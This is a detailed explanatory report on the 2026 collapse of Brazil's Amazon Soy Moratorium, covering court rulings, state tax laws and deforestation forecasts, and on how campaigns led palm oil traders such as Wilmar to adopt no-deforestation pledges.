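Dias Toffoli, a Supreme Court justice, made this complaint in August 2026. TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja* reports him saying that a producer could legally grow soy on such land but could not sell the crop, and that this hurt small and medium producers but not large ones. He also doubted that the rule protected the environment, since the owner could still use the land to produce something else.

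Aprosoja, the national association of soy growers, argues that the pact should have ended when Brazil passed the Forest Code in 2012. Greenpeace had asked in 2006 for a ban that would last until Brazil had proper legal controls, and in Aprosoja's view the code supplied them. Instead, the members renewed the pact indefinitely in 2016, and only they would decide when Brazil's controls were good enough.

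The opponents also objected that the buyers had set their terms together. A farmer who dislikes one trader's conditions can normally try its competitors, but under the pact they all imposed the same condition and checked the same block list. Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026), a law firm's account of the competition case, describes the complaint as being about a "collective boycott" by buyers. Agreements between rivals not to deal with somebody are usually suspect under competition law, even if the motive is good.

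Farmers had no vote on the moratorium because they did not sit on the Soy Working Group. ABIOVE's president, André Nassar, offered Aprosoja a seat, Swissinfo reports, but one seat would not have let farmers block a rule that only they had to follow.

The pact added to the grievance by blocking whole farms, including fields that had broken no rule. Aprosoja's Mato Grosso branch, Aprosoja-MT, estimated that the pact shut out 4,000 properties and had cost the state about R$20 billion ($3.8 billion) in lost income. Both estimates come from the pact's chief opponent, and the first is nearly twice ABIOVE's count of offending properties in the state.

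### What the defenders reply

The fullest reply is *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, *Science*, July 2026), which argues that the pact restricted soy farmers very little. Most of the clearing since July 2008 also broke the Forest Code, so the end of the pact frees only about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared land suitable for soy, mostly on properties that don't grow any. Existing soy farms have only about 60,000 hectares of forest that their owners could still legally clear, less than 1% of the Amazon's soy area. The same farms have 1.7 million hectares of open land that was eligible under the pact, enough to expand the crop by nearly 20%.

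Landowners who didn't yet grow soy had more to lose. Rausch and colleagues count 9.1 million hectares of private forest that is suitable for soy and that owners could legally clear under the Forest Code. The pact made this forest less valuable to anyone who hoped to clear it and sell it to a soy farmer. Rausch and colleagues infer that some of the opposition came from people who profit from expanding the frontier. In *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (Bouças, 2026), Aprosoja said that if the study was counting legally clearable land, it was only measuring the rights that farmers had lost to a private restriction, without compensation.

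The two sides largely describe the same loss, but they disagree about whether a legal right to clear forest should come with a fair chance of selling the crop. The moratorium's defenders think it shouldn't, because a company may choose what it buys. That position is easier to accept when one company in ten refuses a farmer's soy than when companies with 90% of the market do.

Rausch and colleagues compared average prices paid to farmers in markets under the pact with prices in nearby regions outside it, and found no systematic difference. Buyers who collude usually do so to pay less, so this is good evidence against price-fixing. Tiago Reis, a co-author who works for WWF-Brazil, went further and told Bouças that the study disproved both the cartel accusation and the claim that producers had lost money.

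The price comparison can't support all of that. An average reveals little about the minority of farmers on the block list, who usually had to accept a lower price from companies outside the pact. A joint refusal to buy can harm the farmer it targets even if all her neighbours get the full price.

Some opponents denied that the pact had reduced deforestation. In the Supreme Court case, an agribusiness group used a study by the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation to support this claim (Repórter Brasil, 2026). Experts interviewed by Repórter Brasil said the study's methods were flawed, and most published research finds that the pact did reduce deforestation.

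### A tax law, a competition case and a frozen court fight

Mato Grosso's law 12.709/2024 denies tax incentives and public land to agribusiness companies that take part in agreements stricter than Brazilian environmental law. The state said it was not forbidding anyone to join the moratorium. It argued that the law only set conditions for receiving public money, according to a vote by Flávio Dino, the Supreme Court justice in charge of the case. According to Dialogue Earth's *Could end of soy pact lead to Amazon deforestation surge?*, a representative of the federal attorney general later took the opposite view, warning that a state could use its taxing power to punish companies for protecting more forest than the law requires.

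Four left-wing and green parties challenged the law. Some press reports name ABIOVE as the plaintiff, but the court president's vote names the Communist Party of Brazil (Fachin, 2025). Dino suspended the law in December 2024, shortly before it was due to take effect. In April 2025 he partly reversed his decision, reasoning that a private pact could not dictate how a state awards its tax incentives, and let the law take effect on 1 January 2026 (*No STF, Toffoli vota contra suspensão de processos sobre moratória da soja*, 2026). This gave the traders more than eight months to decide what to do. The full court later backed him by seven votes to three.

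They could not avoid the problem by buying more soy in other states. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws, and by July 2026 legislators in Pará and Goiás were considering them too, according to Bouças.

Committees of Congress, the national farm confederation and Aprosoja-MT had complained to CADE, the competition authority. In August 2025, CADE's investigative branch opened a case against ABIOVE, the grain exporters' association ANEC and about 30 companies. It ordered them to suspend the moratorium at once or pay R$250,000 a day. A federal court stayed the order a few days later, but the case continued.

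ABIOVE then asked the Supreme Court to freeze every proceeding about the pact. Justice Dino agreed in November 2025, on the grounds that so many overlapping disputes were causing legal confusion before the court had made its final ruling (Dino, 2025). His order halted CADE's case and several lawsuits, including one in which an association of Mato Grosso's municipalities sought compensation for tax revenue it said the pact had cost them. One of the halted suits sought more than R$1 billion.

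### The traders leave

On 5 January 2026 Mato Grosso's governor, Mauro Mendes, announced that ABIOVE had notified the state that it and major traders were leaving the moratorium. ABIOVE confirmed only that it had "initiated talks" on leaving, according to Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026). But by then the moratorium's website no longer listed ABIOVE or about two-thirds of the participating companies.

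ABIOVE said any company could stay in the pact if it gave up the tax breaks. Most traders, including Amaggi and Glencore, ended their commitments in the following weeks. By July the website listed no signatories, according to Mongabay (2026).

No participant had formally declared the moratorium over, according to AP's *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* (2026). But André Lima, the environment ministry's secretary for deforestation control, told AP that week that he considered it finished.

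### How much money was at stake

In a preliminary audit, Mato Grosso's audit court, which checks the state's spending, estimated that the pact's members received at least R$4.7 billion in tax benefits from 2019 to 2024. That was about 28% of everything the state waived under the programme in those years. Four traders received most of it, according to Veja's *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões*. The yearly averages below are the six-year totals divided by six, converted at the exchange rate Swissinfo used.

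| Company | Benefits, 2019–2024 (R$ million) | Average per year (R$ million) | Average per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunge | 1,560 | 260 | 49 |
| ADM | 1,310 | 218 | 41 |
| Cofco | 661 | 110 | 21 |
| Cargill | 594 | 99 | 19 |
| All members identified | 4,700 | 783 | 148 |

Lucas Beber, the president of Aprosoja-MT, gave AP a much higher figure, about R$4 billion a year, which he attributed to state estimates. That is so close to the audit's six-year total that it suggests the two were confused. The audit is the safer source, although it is preliminary and gives a minimum.

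Customers would have had to pay roughly $6 more a tonne to keep the traders in the pact, if the $148 million a year were spread over all the soy grown in the Amazon biome. That crop was about 25 million tonnes in 2022/23, assuming 3.5 tonnes from each of 7.28 million hectares. But most buyers had not asked for the pact. If the European Union, which takes about 19% of the biome's soy, had covered the whole sum, it would have paid about $30 more a tonne. European retailers threatened to stop buying, but there is no sign that they offered to pay more.

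Competition between the traders made it even harder to stay in the moratorium. In 2006 they had all signed together, so none gave an advantage to a rival. In 2026 a trader that stayed while the others left would have paid more tax than its rivals while bidding against them for the same beans. For Bunge, the difference would have been about R$260 million a year if its tax benefits had continued at the same rate.

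The traders also had legal reasons to leave. CADE might still have fined them, and they could not know in January how the Supreme Court would rule. But the competition case had been on hold since November, and the tax law took effect four days before ABIOVE's notice became public, so the tax law probably explains why they left when they did. Lis Cunha of Greenpeace told Swissinfo that the exit was a business choice, not a legal necessity. That is fair, although Mato Grosso had deliberately made staying more expensive.

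### Lawful, but still expensive

The Supreme Court sent the dispute to mediation in March 2026. The two sides could not agree, so the justices decided the case on 12 August.

The justices had to decide two questions, one of which was whether the pact was lawful. Dino held that companies were exercising their ordinary freedom to choose what they buy, and that the pact was not a competition offence. Five justices joined him, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*. The other three thought CADE should decide whether the pact was valid. One of them, Toffoli, said he personally regarded it as a cartel.

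Dino held that states could withhold tax benefits from the pact's members, because a state may attach conditions to its incentives. Only the court's president, Edson Fachin, disagreed, arguing that a state could not use its tax system to penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires.

The two halves of the ruling are logically consistent, since a company can be free to join the pact without being entitled to tax benefits while it takes part, though Greenpeace Brazil's legal coordinator, Angela Barbarulo, told AP that they appeared to contradict each other. In practice, the half on tax benefits mattered more. A favourable ruling on the pact alone would have removed the threat of prosecution, but the traders would still have had to give up the tax benefits to rejoin. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling as an endorsement of voluntary commitments and spoke of the moratorium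 in the past tense.

The court also ordered CADE to close its case, which CADE did in September without deciding whether the pact had harmed competition. Aprosoja-MT objected, arguing that some of the traders' conduct could still justify an investigation and that CADE should preserve and publish the evidence it had collected. On 7 October CADE rejected these arguments, made its decision final and fined the association R$250,000 for trying to delay the process. A week later a federal court suspended collection of the fine.

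The companies won in court, where six justices held that the pact broke no competition law. But nobody had fully examined the economic complaint against them, and the authority with the staff and evidence to study the pact's effects on farmers never reached a conclusion.

### What the collapse may cost in forest

Rausch and colleagues forecast that without the pact, landholders will clear an extra 1.4 ± 0.67 million hectares of Amazon forest over the next decade. The central estimate is about 17% of the forest the Brazilian Amazon lost in the previous ten years. Clearing that much forest would release about 745 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly Canada's annual emissions.

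The reasoning is that soy buyers will again pay for newly cleared land, so farmers and speculators will have more reason to clear forest. Rausch and colleagues are particularly worried about 28.7 million hectares of public forest suitable for soy that the government has not assigned to any use, because land-grabbers often target such areas.

The forecast has the same uncertainties as the 2020 study it is based on. It also leaves out the growth of the biofuel industry in the Amazon, which could make the loss larger. Less clearing in the Cerrado might offset part of the damage if the pact had been pushing some clearing there.

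Forecasts differ on how much deforestation will follow the moratorium's collapse. Eduardo Vanin, a soy market analyst at the financial firm Marex, told DW for *Brazil's Soy Industry Gives Deforestation a Green Light* that he expected about 150,000 hectares of additional soy in Mato Grosso, but no dramatic jump in deforestation. The Amazon Environmental Research Institute (IPAM), a Brazilian group, estimated that clearing in the Amazon could increase by up to 30% by 2045.

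The *Science* paper also came partly from participants in the dispute. WWF-Switzerland helped to fund it, and its six authors include Reis of WWF-Brazil and Cristiane Mazzetti of Greenpeace Brazil. Both organisations had belonged to the Working Group and were presenting arguments to the Supreme Court, which ruled less than four weeks after the paper appeared. The paper discloses all of this, and its data and code are public, but its forecast still deserves an independent check.

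### Buyers in Europe, and proposals for a successor

On 26 January a group of retailers, including Tesco, Sainsbury's, Aldi and Lidl, wrote to the heads of ADM, Bunge, Cargill, Louis Dreyfus and Cofco. Asda and Marks & Spencer, which had joined the original alliance with McDonald's in 2006, also signed. The retailers said they would keep refusing soy from Amazon land cleared after 2008. They asked each trader to say by 16 February whether it would rejoin the pact on its own, whether it would keep the 2008 cut-off date and how it would prove compliance, according to Brasil 247's *Varejo europeu mantém veto à soja da Amazônia após saída da moratória*. They planned to review their business with each trader based on its answers.

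The letter did not bring the traders back, and by July the list of signatories was empty. A similar threat had worked in 2006, when Europe was a much more important customer and nobody was paying the traders to refuse. In 2025 Brazil exported about 108 million tonnes of soybeans, of which China bought more than 85 million.

Rausch and colleagues report that in June 2026 the office of the US Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law in a decision supporting a 25% tariff on Brazil. The office argued that the law gave Brazil an unfair trade advantage by discouraging voluntary forest protection.

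ABIOVE says each company will now meet its customers' environmental demands individually. Rausch and colleagues expect this to work badly. Each trader would have to pay for its own monitoring, and a farmer refused by one company could try another with looser rules, as ranchers do with slaughterhouses. A trader could also sell clean soy to Europe and send soy from newly cleared land to less demanding customers. Farmers would then lose little by clearing land, because the same company would still buy their crop.

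Several proposals would keep a common system:

- **A public list of clean farms.** A 2023 decree already allows the environment ministry to publish a list of rural properties with no deforestation since 2008. Buyers of any crop could use it, and it could extend to the Cerrado. Rausch and colleagues favour this, or an independent monitoring system run by campaign groups and trade associations.
- **The Green Grains Protocol.** Federal prosecutors run this scheme in Pará and want to extend it to the whole country. Companies promise not to buy soy from illegally cleared land, do their own monitoring and hire auditors to check a sample of purchases. It closely resembles the prosecutors' agreements with meatpackers.
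- **A later cut-off date.** Some people want to revive the moratorium with a cut-off in 2020, to match the EU Deforestation Regulation. That would forgive 12 years of clearing and move the date for a second time.
- **Certification.** Ronaldo Fernandes, an analyst at the Brazilian consultancy Royal Rural, told Dialogue Earth that certificates cost more but are legally more comfortable for importers, because the certifier takes on the responsibility.

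The state tax laws are an obstacle to every proposal that goes beyond the Forest Code. If a group of traders used the public list to refuse soy from legally cleared farms, Mato Grosso could withdraw their benefits again. Even a company acting alone might be at risk, because the law's challengers read it as covering companies' internal purchasing policies as well as joint agreements, according to STF (2025), a Supreme Court decision on the case. The Green Grains Protocol should be safe because it requires only compliance with the law, but it would therefore not protect the 9.1 million hectares of private forest that owners may legally clear.

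Aprosoja-MT has promised to fight any new agreement that brings back the old restrictions. Lisandro Inakake of Imaflora, which used to coordinate the pact's audits, told Dialogue Earth that building a similar mechanism would be almost impossible.

### Clearing fell anyway, at least at first

Deforestation did not rise in the months after the traders left. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026), published on 16 October, estimates that the Legal Amazon lost 3,335 square kilometres between August 2025 and July 2026. That is 42% less than the year before and the lowest total since the survey began in 1988. Clearing in Mato Grosso fell by 46.7%, to 849 square kilometres, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Inpe* reports. The Cerrado lost 5,517 square kilometres, 24% less than the year before.

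Aprosoja had already used an earlier fall in satellite alerts to dispute the *Science* forecast. The new figures show that Brazil can reduce clearing while a private pact is collapsing. But only seven of the twelve months they cover came after the traders' exit, and they would barely reflect clearing by a rancher who started in February because he expected to sell to a soy farmer in 2030.

The government was also enforcing the law much harder. Over four years IBAMA embargoed more than 18,000 square kilometres and issued R$11.8 billion in fines for vegetation offences, according to Sampi's *Amazônia e cerrado têm menor desmatamento já registrado* (2026). Landholders who cleared forest could lose access to farm credit. Veja's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado* says that no single measure explains the decline in deforestation, and that INPE will revise the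 Amazon figure after examining more images.

The low total makes the central forecast look high for the next few years. An extra 14,000 square kilometres over a decade would average 1,400 a year, equal to 42% of the total area that landholders cleared in 2025/26. The forecast is easier to believe if enforcement weakens, as it did under President Jair Bolsonaro from 2019 to 2022.

That became less likely in the short term on 25 October, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won re-election with 51.78% of the vote against Bolsonaro's son Flávio. But the incoming Congress is hostile to his environmental policy. Brazil's Climate Observatory, a coalition of 172 organisations, estimates that seven in ten of the new lawmakers oppose its agenda, according to Boston 25 News' *Environmentalists celebrate Lula's reelection in Brazil*. Congress was already advancing a bill to limit IBAMA's use of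 satellite images in enforcement.

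## How did a campaign against Kit Kat lead to pledges by palm oil traders?

Palm oil traders made their pledges one company at a time. Greenpeace began a campaign against Nestlé's Kit Kat bar in March 2010 and won a new buying policy from Nestlé within two months. Wilmar, a Singapore company, did not agree to the same demand until December 2013. It processed or traded more than 45% of the world's palm oil, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wilmar Commits Deforestation Free Palm Oil* (2013). The other large traders made similar promises within a year of Wilmar's pledge.

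### Nestlé gives way in two months

When Greenpeace published *Caught Red-Handed* on 17 March 2010, some companies had already stopped buying from Sinar Mas, the Indonesian producer it accused of clearing rainforest and peat. Unilever had cancelled a $30 million contract at the end of 2009, and Kraft had followed early in 2010. Nestlé preferred to leave the problem to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, to which it and several Sinar Mas companies belonged. But Nestlé had told Greenpeace that every supplier had received a code with "non-negotiable" principles, one of which was to obey local law. Greenpeace could therefore accuse Nestlé of ignoring its own rules, much as it had used McDonald's old promise about beef against McDonald's.

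Nestlé put its share of the world's palm oil at only 0.7%. Like McDonald's, it was useful to campaigners mainly because shoppers knew its brands.

Greenpeace released the report with a video parodying Kit Kat's "Have a break" advertisements. In the video, a bored office worker unwraps a bar and bites into an orangutan's bloody finger. About 100 activists, some in orangutan costumes, went to Nestlé's headquarters and to factories in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands to appeal to the staff, according to Greenpeace's *Nestle concedes its products play part in rainforest destruction*.

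Nestlé dropped Sinar Mas almost immediately, but Sinar Mas's palm oil could still reach Kit Kats through Cargill and other suppliers. Greenpeace made this point in a statement reproduced in Pick-upau's *Nestlé continues*, and it kept campaigning. For the next two months, the dispute was about these indirect supplies.

Nestlé made things worse by getting YouTube to take the video down on copyright grounds. Greenpeace put it on Vimeo, where it had over 100,000 views within 20 hours of the launch, on top of 40,000 on YouTube, according to RepRisk, a firm that tracks companies' reputational risks. Nestlé also deleted critical comments from its Facebook page. SmartBrief's *Dear Nestlé* recounts that whoever ran the page told one critic "it's our page, we set the rules", and later apologised. Two years later, *Crisis Communication @ Nestlé*, by Nestlé risk manager Schaedeli (2012), listed the video's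 removal and the deleted comments among the company's mistakes, along with "lack of transparency and apparent unconcern".

Greenpeace had planned for a campaign lasting months. It emailed supporters a new task every week, such as calling Nestlé's customer care line. Activists interrupted a speech with a banner asking Nestlé to give orangutans a break, according to IE Publishing's *Give the orangutans a break*.

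Engaging Networks' *Greenpeace UK giving the orangutan a break* reports final totals of over 1.6 million video views and over 200,000 emails to Nestlé, 25,000 of them from Britain. Engaging Networks supplied the email tool, so it was well placed to count the emails, but it was also advertising its product. Fewer than 1.6 million people must have seen the video, because some watched it more than once. Nestlé sold a billion products a day, so the people who wrote to it were a tiny fraction of its customers.

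On 17 May, two months after the campaign's launch, Nestlé's director of operations, José Lopez, announced a new policy at a palm oil conference in Kuala Lumpur. Nestlé would invite The Forest Trust, a non-profit that advises companies on supply chains, to audit its suppliers. It would cancel contracts with any firm cutting down rainforest for palm oil, according to The Independent's *Online protest drives Nestlé to environmentally friendly palm oil* (2010). The trust's founder, Scott Poynton, had helped Nestlé write the policy and had explained the company's position to Greenpeace. In *No Deforestation*, Poynton calls the policy the first commitment of its kind in the world.

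### No sign of lost sales

Nestlé gave way without any visible loss of business. Kit Kat "performed well" across Europe in the first half of the year, according to Nestlé's *Half-Yearly Report* (2010). At the end of June the company's market value was 176 billion Swiss francs, 20% more than a year earlier. Nestlé UK's *UK Media statement on half year sales* (2010) did not list Kit Kat among the company's successes in Britain, but it reported that sales of Aero, which also contained palm oil, were up 4.8%.

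The blog GreenMonk claimed that Nestlé's share price fell in the first days of the campaign. A comparison with the previous June would miss a short dip, so the claim may be true. But Nestlé had 10,000 brands, so even a bad year for Kit Kat would have cost it little. Its managers were probably worried that the campaign might damage the company's reputation, as the British supermarkets had been about theirs in 2006.

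### Sinar Mas loses its customers

Greenpeace also kept pressuring Golden Agri-Resources (GAR), the palm oil arm of Sinar Mas and the world's second-largest palm planter. According to Poynton, campaigners thought the rest of the industry would follow if GAR gave in.

Mars dropped GAR in March 2010, the same month Nestlé did. In August GAR published an audit of its own practices. Burger King cancelled its contract in September because of what the audit contained, according to Greenpeace's *Giant Indonesian palm oil company announces plan to halt forest destruction* (2011). The Roundtable also criticised GAR that month.

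With Poynton's help, GAR then began negotiating with Greenpeace, and it announced a forest policy on 9 February 2011. GAR promised not to clear land of high conservation value or forest that stored a lot of carbon. TriplePundit reported that the provisional limit was 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare. *Palm Oil Giant Vows To Spare Most Valuable Indonesian Rainforest* (Harvey, 2011) pointed out at the time that GAR could still clear forest below that limit.

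The contracts were probably worth little to GAR. Unilever's was worth $30 million, while GAR's market value was about $5 billion. But five well-known companies had left in ten months, and others might have followed.

Asia Pulp & Paper, a sister company of GAR, held out for longer. Its first official meeting with Greenpeace, which Poynton opened in Geneva in June 2012, was tense. In February 2013 the company stopped the clearing of natural forest throughout its supply chain.

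### Smoke over Singapore

Wilmar's own plantations supplied less than 4% of the palm oil it traded and refined, according to a Greenpeace estimate that edie reported. A policy for those plantations alone would have left out nearly all the palm oil it handled.

In June 2013, fires in Sumatra covered Singapore in smoke, and pollution there reached nearly twice the previous record. Glenn Hurowitz, the American founder of the campaign group Forest Heroes, went on Bloomberg Television and blamed Wilmar, the world's largest buyer of palm oil. He acknowledged that the company ran its own plantations well and forbade burning on them, but he held it responsible for what its suppliers did, according to Grist's *48 hours that changed the future of rainforests*.

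Wilmar's chief executive, Kuok Khoon Hong, heard about the interview from his wife. He wrote to ask Hurowitz why he was so angry, and Hurowitz flew to Singapore to meet him. Wilmar also brought in Poynton. By August Kuok had decided to change how Wilmar bought palm oil, according to Jeremy Goon, the company's head of sustainability.

But Kuok wanted the other traders to adopt the same policy. He thought that if Wilmar acted alone, it would seem to have surrendered to campaigners, and its competitors would be less likely to follow. Unilever, the largest user of palm oil and Wilmar's most important customer, also wanted the whole industry to agree through the Roundtable. Poynton and Hurowitz thought this was hopeless, because the company that wanted to do least could always refuse to sign. At least three Roundtable members did reject a draft that Wilmar and Unilever had negotiated.

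Kuok had promised to show Greenpeace his draft policy but kept delaying. In October Greenpeace lost patience and published *License to Kill*, a report attacking Wilmar, and activists broke into one of the company's plantations to hang banners. In November campaigners rallied at the Michigan headquarters of Kellogg's, which was setting up a snack business with Wilmar in Asia. They called on Kellogg's to end the partnership unless Wilmar adopted a no-deforestation policy, according to Mongabay's *A landmark year for forests* (2014). Kellogg's chief executive phoned Kuok to ask him to remove deforestation from Wilmar's supply chain.

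### A line in a contract

Poynton had asked Greenpeace to hold off further protests until 5 December, the date by which the Roundtable companies had promised to decide. On 28 November Kuok said he would sign only if Cargill and another trader, Musim Mas, did too. The next day he said he was ready to sign, but Unilever and other customers objected to Wilmar breaking ranks, and he changed his mind again. Over dinner in Singapore on 4 December, he told Hurowitz and Poynton that he would sign if they could get Unilever's support.

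They emailed Unilever's chief executive, Paul Polman, that his company was now the biggest obstacle to change in the industry. The next morning they met Marc Engel, Unilever's head of procurement. Engel could not sign the joint policy, but Wilmar was about to win a large share of a new Unilever contract, and Engel offered to award it only if Wilmar adopted its own policy. Kuok agreed by telephone, and Wilmar published its policy just before midnight.

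Wilmar and Unilever presented this as a partnership, with a joint memorandum described in Food Ingredients First's *Wilmar International Announces No Deforestation Policy on Palm Oil* (2013). But according to Poynton and Goon, Unilever had opposed Wilmar acting alone until that week. Unilever declined to comment to Grist. Unilever's contract condition made acting alone much safer for Wilmar, because the company was Wilmar's most important customer and could no longer object to the policy.

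The people involved disagree about how much the protests influenced Kuok. Hurowitz landed in Singapore on 4 December, learned that Kuok was wavering, and emailed him a picture of the rally at Kellogg's. "Every one of your customers' headquarters is going to look like this," he remembers writing. Goon told Grist that the email made very little difference, because Kuok had already decided on the policy and was waiting for the right time. Kuok told BusinessWeek that he had become an environmentalist a few years earlier.

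Hurowitz has an interest in claiming credit, and Goon in denying that Wilmar gave in to pressure. But Goon also conceded that the more important campaigns, which had targeted Wilmar, were "essential to this whole equation". Campaigners had been working on palm oil for about seven years by then, and the haze gave them an opportunity they had not created. Investors seem to have mattered less. They play no part in Grist's detailed account of the negotiation, and Wilmar's *First Update Report on its No Deforestation No Peat And No Exploitation* describes a briefing for investors and banks that took place three months after the pledge.

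### What Wilmar promised

Wilmar's *No Deforestation, No Peat, No Exploitation Policy* (2013) gave this type of commitment its usual name, an NDPE policy. It forbids burning, exploiting workers or local people, and clearing forest or other land of high conservation value. It also forbids new planting on peat of any depth, which was stricter than Indonesian law. Wilmar partly postponed the harder questions of how to tell forest from scrub and how to trace the oil.

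The policy's most important term was its scope. It covered every plantation, mill and refinery in which Wilmar had any stake, and "all third-party suppliers from whom we purchase". Wilmar has since called it the industry's first NDPE policy to go beyond a company's own operations. But according to *World's biggest palm oil company pledges to halt deforestation*, GAR and Asia Pulp & Paper had already promised to stop clearing on their suppliers' land.

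Wilmar stopped its own clearing at once and promised not to buy "knowingly" from suppliers who were still clearing. Suppliers had until the end of 2015 to comply with the whole policy. Wilmar would stop buying from any supplier that committed a serious violation and did not immediately act to correct it. It would drop serious repeat offenders even if they took corrective action.

Suppose a company that sells to Wilmar clears 500 hectares of forest for oil palm in 2016. If it stops clearing and makes real progress on repairing the damage, it can keep Wilmar as a customer, at least the first time. Under the Soy Moratorium, soy from those 500 hectares would have been permanently ineligible, even if the farmer cleared no more forest.

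| | Amazon Soy Moratorium | Wilmar's palm oil policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who committed | Most of the soy traders, together | One trader |
| What it refuses | Soy from land cleared after the cut-off date | Palm oil from suppliers that seriously break the policy and don't put it right |
| Who finds violations | The Soy Working Group's yearly survey | Wilmar, its advisers, campaigners and others |
| Block list | One list for all signatories | Wilmar's own list |

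### The other traders follow

By the end of 2014, every other major palm oil trader had made a similar pledge, according to Grist. Many companies had insisted that such a promise was impossible, but that was harder to claim once the largest trader had made one. A trader that still refused could also expect campaigners to target it next.

Cargill extended its promise to every commodity it traded. But some customers had done less than their suppliers. Burger King, which had dropped GAR in 2010, and McDonald's, which had recruited other companies to the soy campaign, still required only Roundtable certification. Kraft had refused to commit to deforestation-free palm oil.

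Although zero-deforestation commitments covered 81% of Indonesia's palm oil exports by 2018, the traders had no common survey or block list. A grower that Wilmar suspended could try another trader, as ranchers did with slaughterhouses, and campaigners might have to prove the same case to each buyer. But separate policies are harder to attack as a collective boycott, and one industry association can't end them all by withdrawing.

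### Five years later

Greenpeace campaigned against Wilmar again in 2018, almost three years after the deadline for Wilmar's suppliers to comply with its policy. In December, Wilmar (2018) announced that from January it would require suppliers to confirm in writing that their whole corporate group would follow the policy.

A palm oil group often owns several plantation companies. If Wilmar checks only the company that sells it oil, the group can clear forest through a second company and sell that company's oil elsewhere. Wilmar maintained that its policy had applied to whole groups since 2013, but if it had enforced the policy that way, it would hardly have needed their written agreement five years later. The announcement is good evidence that enforcement had been weak, though it doesn't show how much forest the suppliers had cleared.

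Wilmar reported in its *Palm NDPE Implementation Annual Report 2023* that 96.7% of its palm volumes came from suppliers with at least a group-level commitment or an action plan on deforestation. The figure shows how widely suppliers had made promises, but a supplier with an action plan may still be clearing forest.

Poynton thinks the companies have kept carrying out their commitments, "sometimes with lapses and challenges". He regrets that the close cooperation between companies and campaigners did not last. Once the campaigns became less intense, many of the people who had negotiated the pledges moved on, and the two sides began to mistrust each other again. He also thinks campaigners overestimated how much deforestation these companies could stop, because governments and smallholders were responsible for part of it.

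## Why did a few trading companies matter so much?

In both soy and palm oil, campaigners could reach thousands of growers through a few companies in the middle of the supply chain. The more of the trade those companies controlled, the more growers a pledge covered.

In 2006 ADM, Bunge and Cargill provided about 60% of the financing for Brazil's soy crop, according to *Eating Up the Amazon*. Bunge alone supplied farmers with nearly $1 billion of seed, fertiliser and other inputs in 2004. For a farmer, losing one of these traders meant losing both a buyer and the means to plant the next crop.

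*NDPE Policies Cover 83% of Palm Oil Refineries; Implementation at 78%* (ten Kate, Kuepper and Piotrowski, 2020) has the best figures for palm oil. It lists the 25 largest refiners in Indonesia and Malaysia, where most of the world's palm oil refineries are. Wilmar had 24% of the two countries' refining capacity, and the four largest refiners together had 47%.

| Chain | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
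| Soy, 2006 | ADM, Bunge and Cargill | About 60% of crop financing in Brazil; almost 80% of soy crushing in the EU |
| Soy, 2006 | Members of the two trade associations behind the moratorium | 92% of Brazil's soy, according to Greenpeace |
| Soy, 2020/21 | Signatories of the moratorium | About 87% of the Amazon biome's soy |
| Palm oil, 2020 | Four largest refiners | 47% of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia |
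| Cattle, 2008–2013 | Four JBS slaughterhouses | 30% of slaughter in the state of Pará |

The cattle figure covers only one state, but size wasn't the meatpackers' main problem anyway, since most ranchers never sold to them directly.

### One trader refuses, then all five

An invented example shows why it matters how many traders refuse. Five traders each buy 200,000 tonnes of soy a year in the same district and earn $10 a tonne. Farms with newly cleared land supply 100,000 tonnes of the total, 20,000 to each trader.

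If one trader refuses this soy, it loses 20,000 tonnes and $200,000 a year. Its four rivals each buy an extra 5,000 tonnes, so the farmers still get the usual price and keep clearing land.

If all five refuse, each still loses 20,000 tonnes at first, but no rival gains. The farmers have no buyer, so those who want to expand plant on old pasture, and the traders can buy that soy. The traders' losses shrink over time, while a trader acting alone would keep losing supply.

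If four traders refuse the soy, the fifth can buy all 100,000 tonnes, 80,000 more than before, and leave 80,000 tonnes of clean soy to the others. With nobody bidding against it, the fifth trader can pay less, and whether farmers clear land depends on how much less. If a farmer with 1,000 hectares of old fields is considering clearing another 100, at 3.5 tonnes a hectare and a profit of $60 a tonne, the new land would earn her $21,000 a year. If the four traders refuse the whole farm's crop, as the moratorium's signatories did, a discount of $6 a tonne on all 3,850 tonnes would cost her $23,100, so clearing would lose her money. If they refused only the soy from the new plot, clearing would stay profitable until the discount reached $60 a tonne.

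The Amazon in 2020/21 resembled this last case. Companies outside the pact had enough market share to buy all the blocked soy, yet most farmers complied. A modest discount on a farm's whole crop, along with the loss of credit, could explain why.

Garrett, Grabs and colleagues (2022) argue in *Should payments for environmental services be used to implement zero-deforestation supply chain policies?* that exclusion works only if the farmer loses more from it than she would earn from the new land, so the companies that have committed need a high share of the market. Nobody knows how high that share must be. Villoria and colleagues tried three thresholds for all the no-deforestation pledges that Brazil's soy traders had made. The pledges cover 75% of Brazil's soy area if one committed buyer in a municipality is enough, 48% if committed buyers need half of the municipality's exports, and 27% if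 they need three-quarters.

### Why the traders preferred a joint pledge

The soy traders' own explanation matches the example. *Why has the Brazilian Cerrado been left behind by voluntary environmental policies?* (Brandão, Cardoso and Garrett) draws on interviews with 26 people, most of them from the industry, about the Amazon pact and the later failure in the Cerrado. The companies had wanted a common rule so that none of them could gain by buying what the others refused. One interviewee compared the pact to having the power to draw the offside line, because the traders could help decide which land clearing counted.

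Wilmar's chief executive wanted the same protection in 2013, and Unilever's contract made up for some of it when he went ahead alone.

But a joint pledge gives the least willing company a veto, as the palm oil traders found at the Roundtable. It also looks like collusion. Reuters' *Brazil farmer lobby asks to lift soybean ban from deforested Amazon rainforest* (2024) reported that Aprosoja-MT called the soy pact "a purchasing cartel" when asking the competition authority to end it. Separate pledges can eventually cover as much of the market. NDPE policies covered 74% of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia in November 2017 and 83% in April 2020, although no single agreement bound the refiners.

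### Buyers who don't ask

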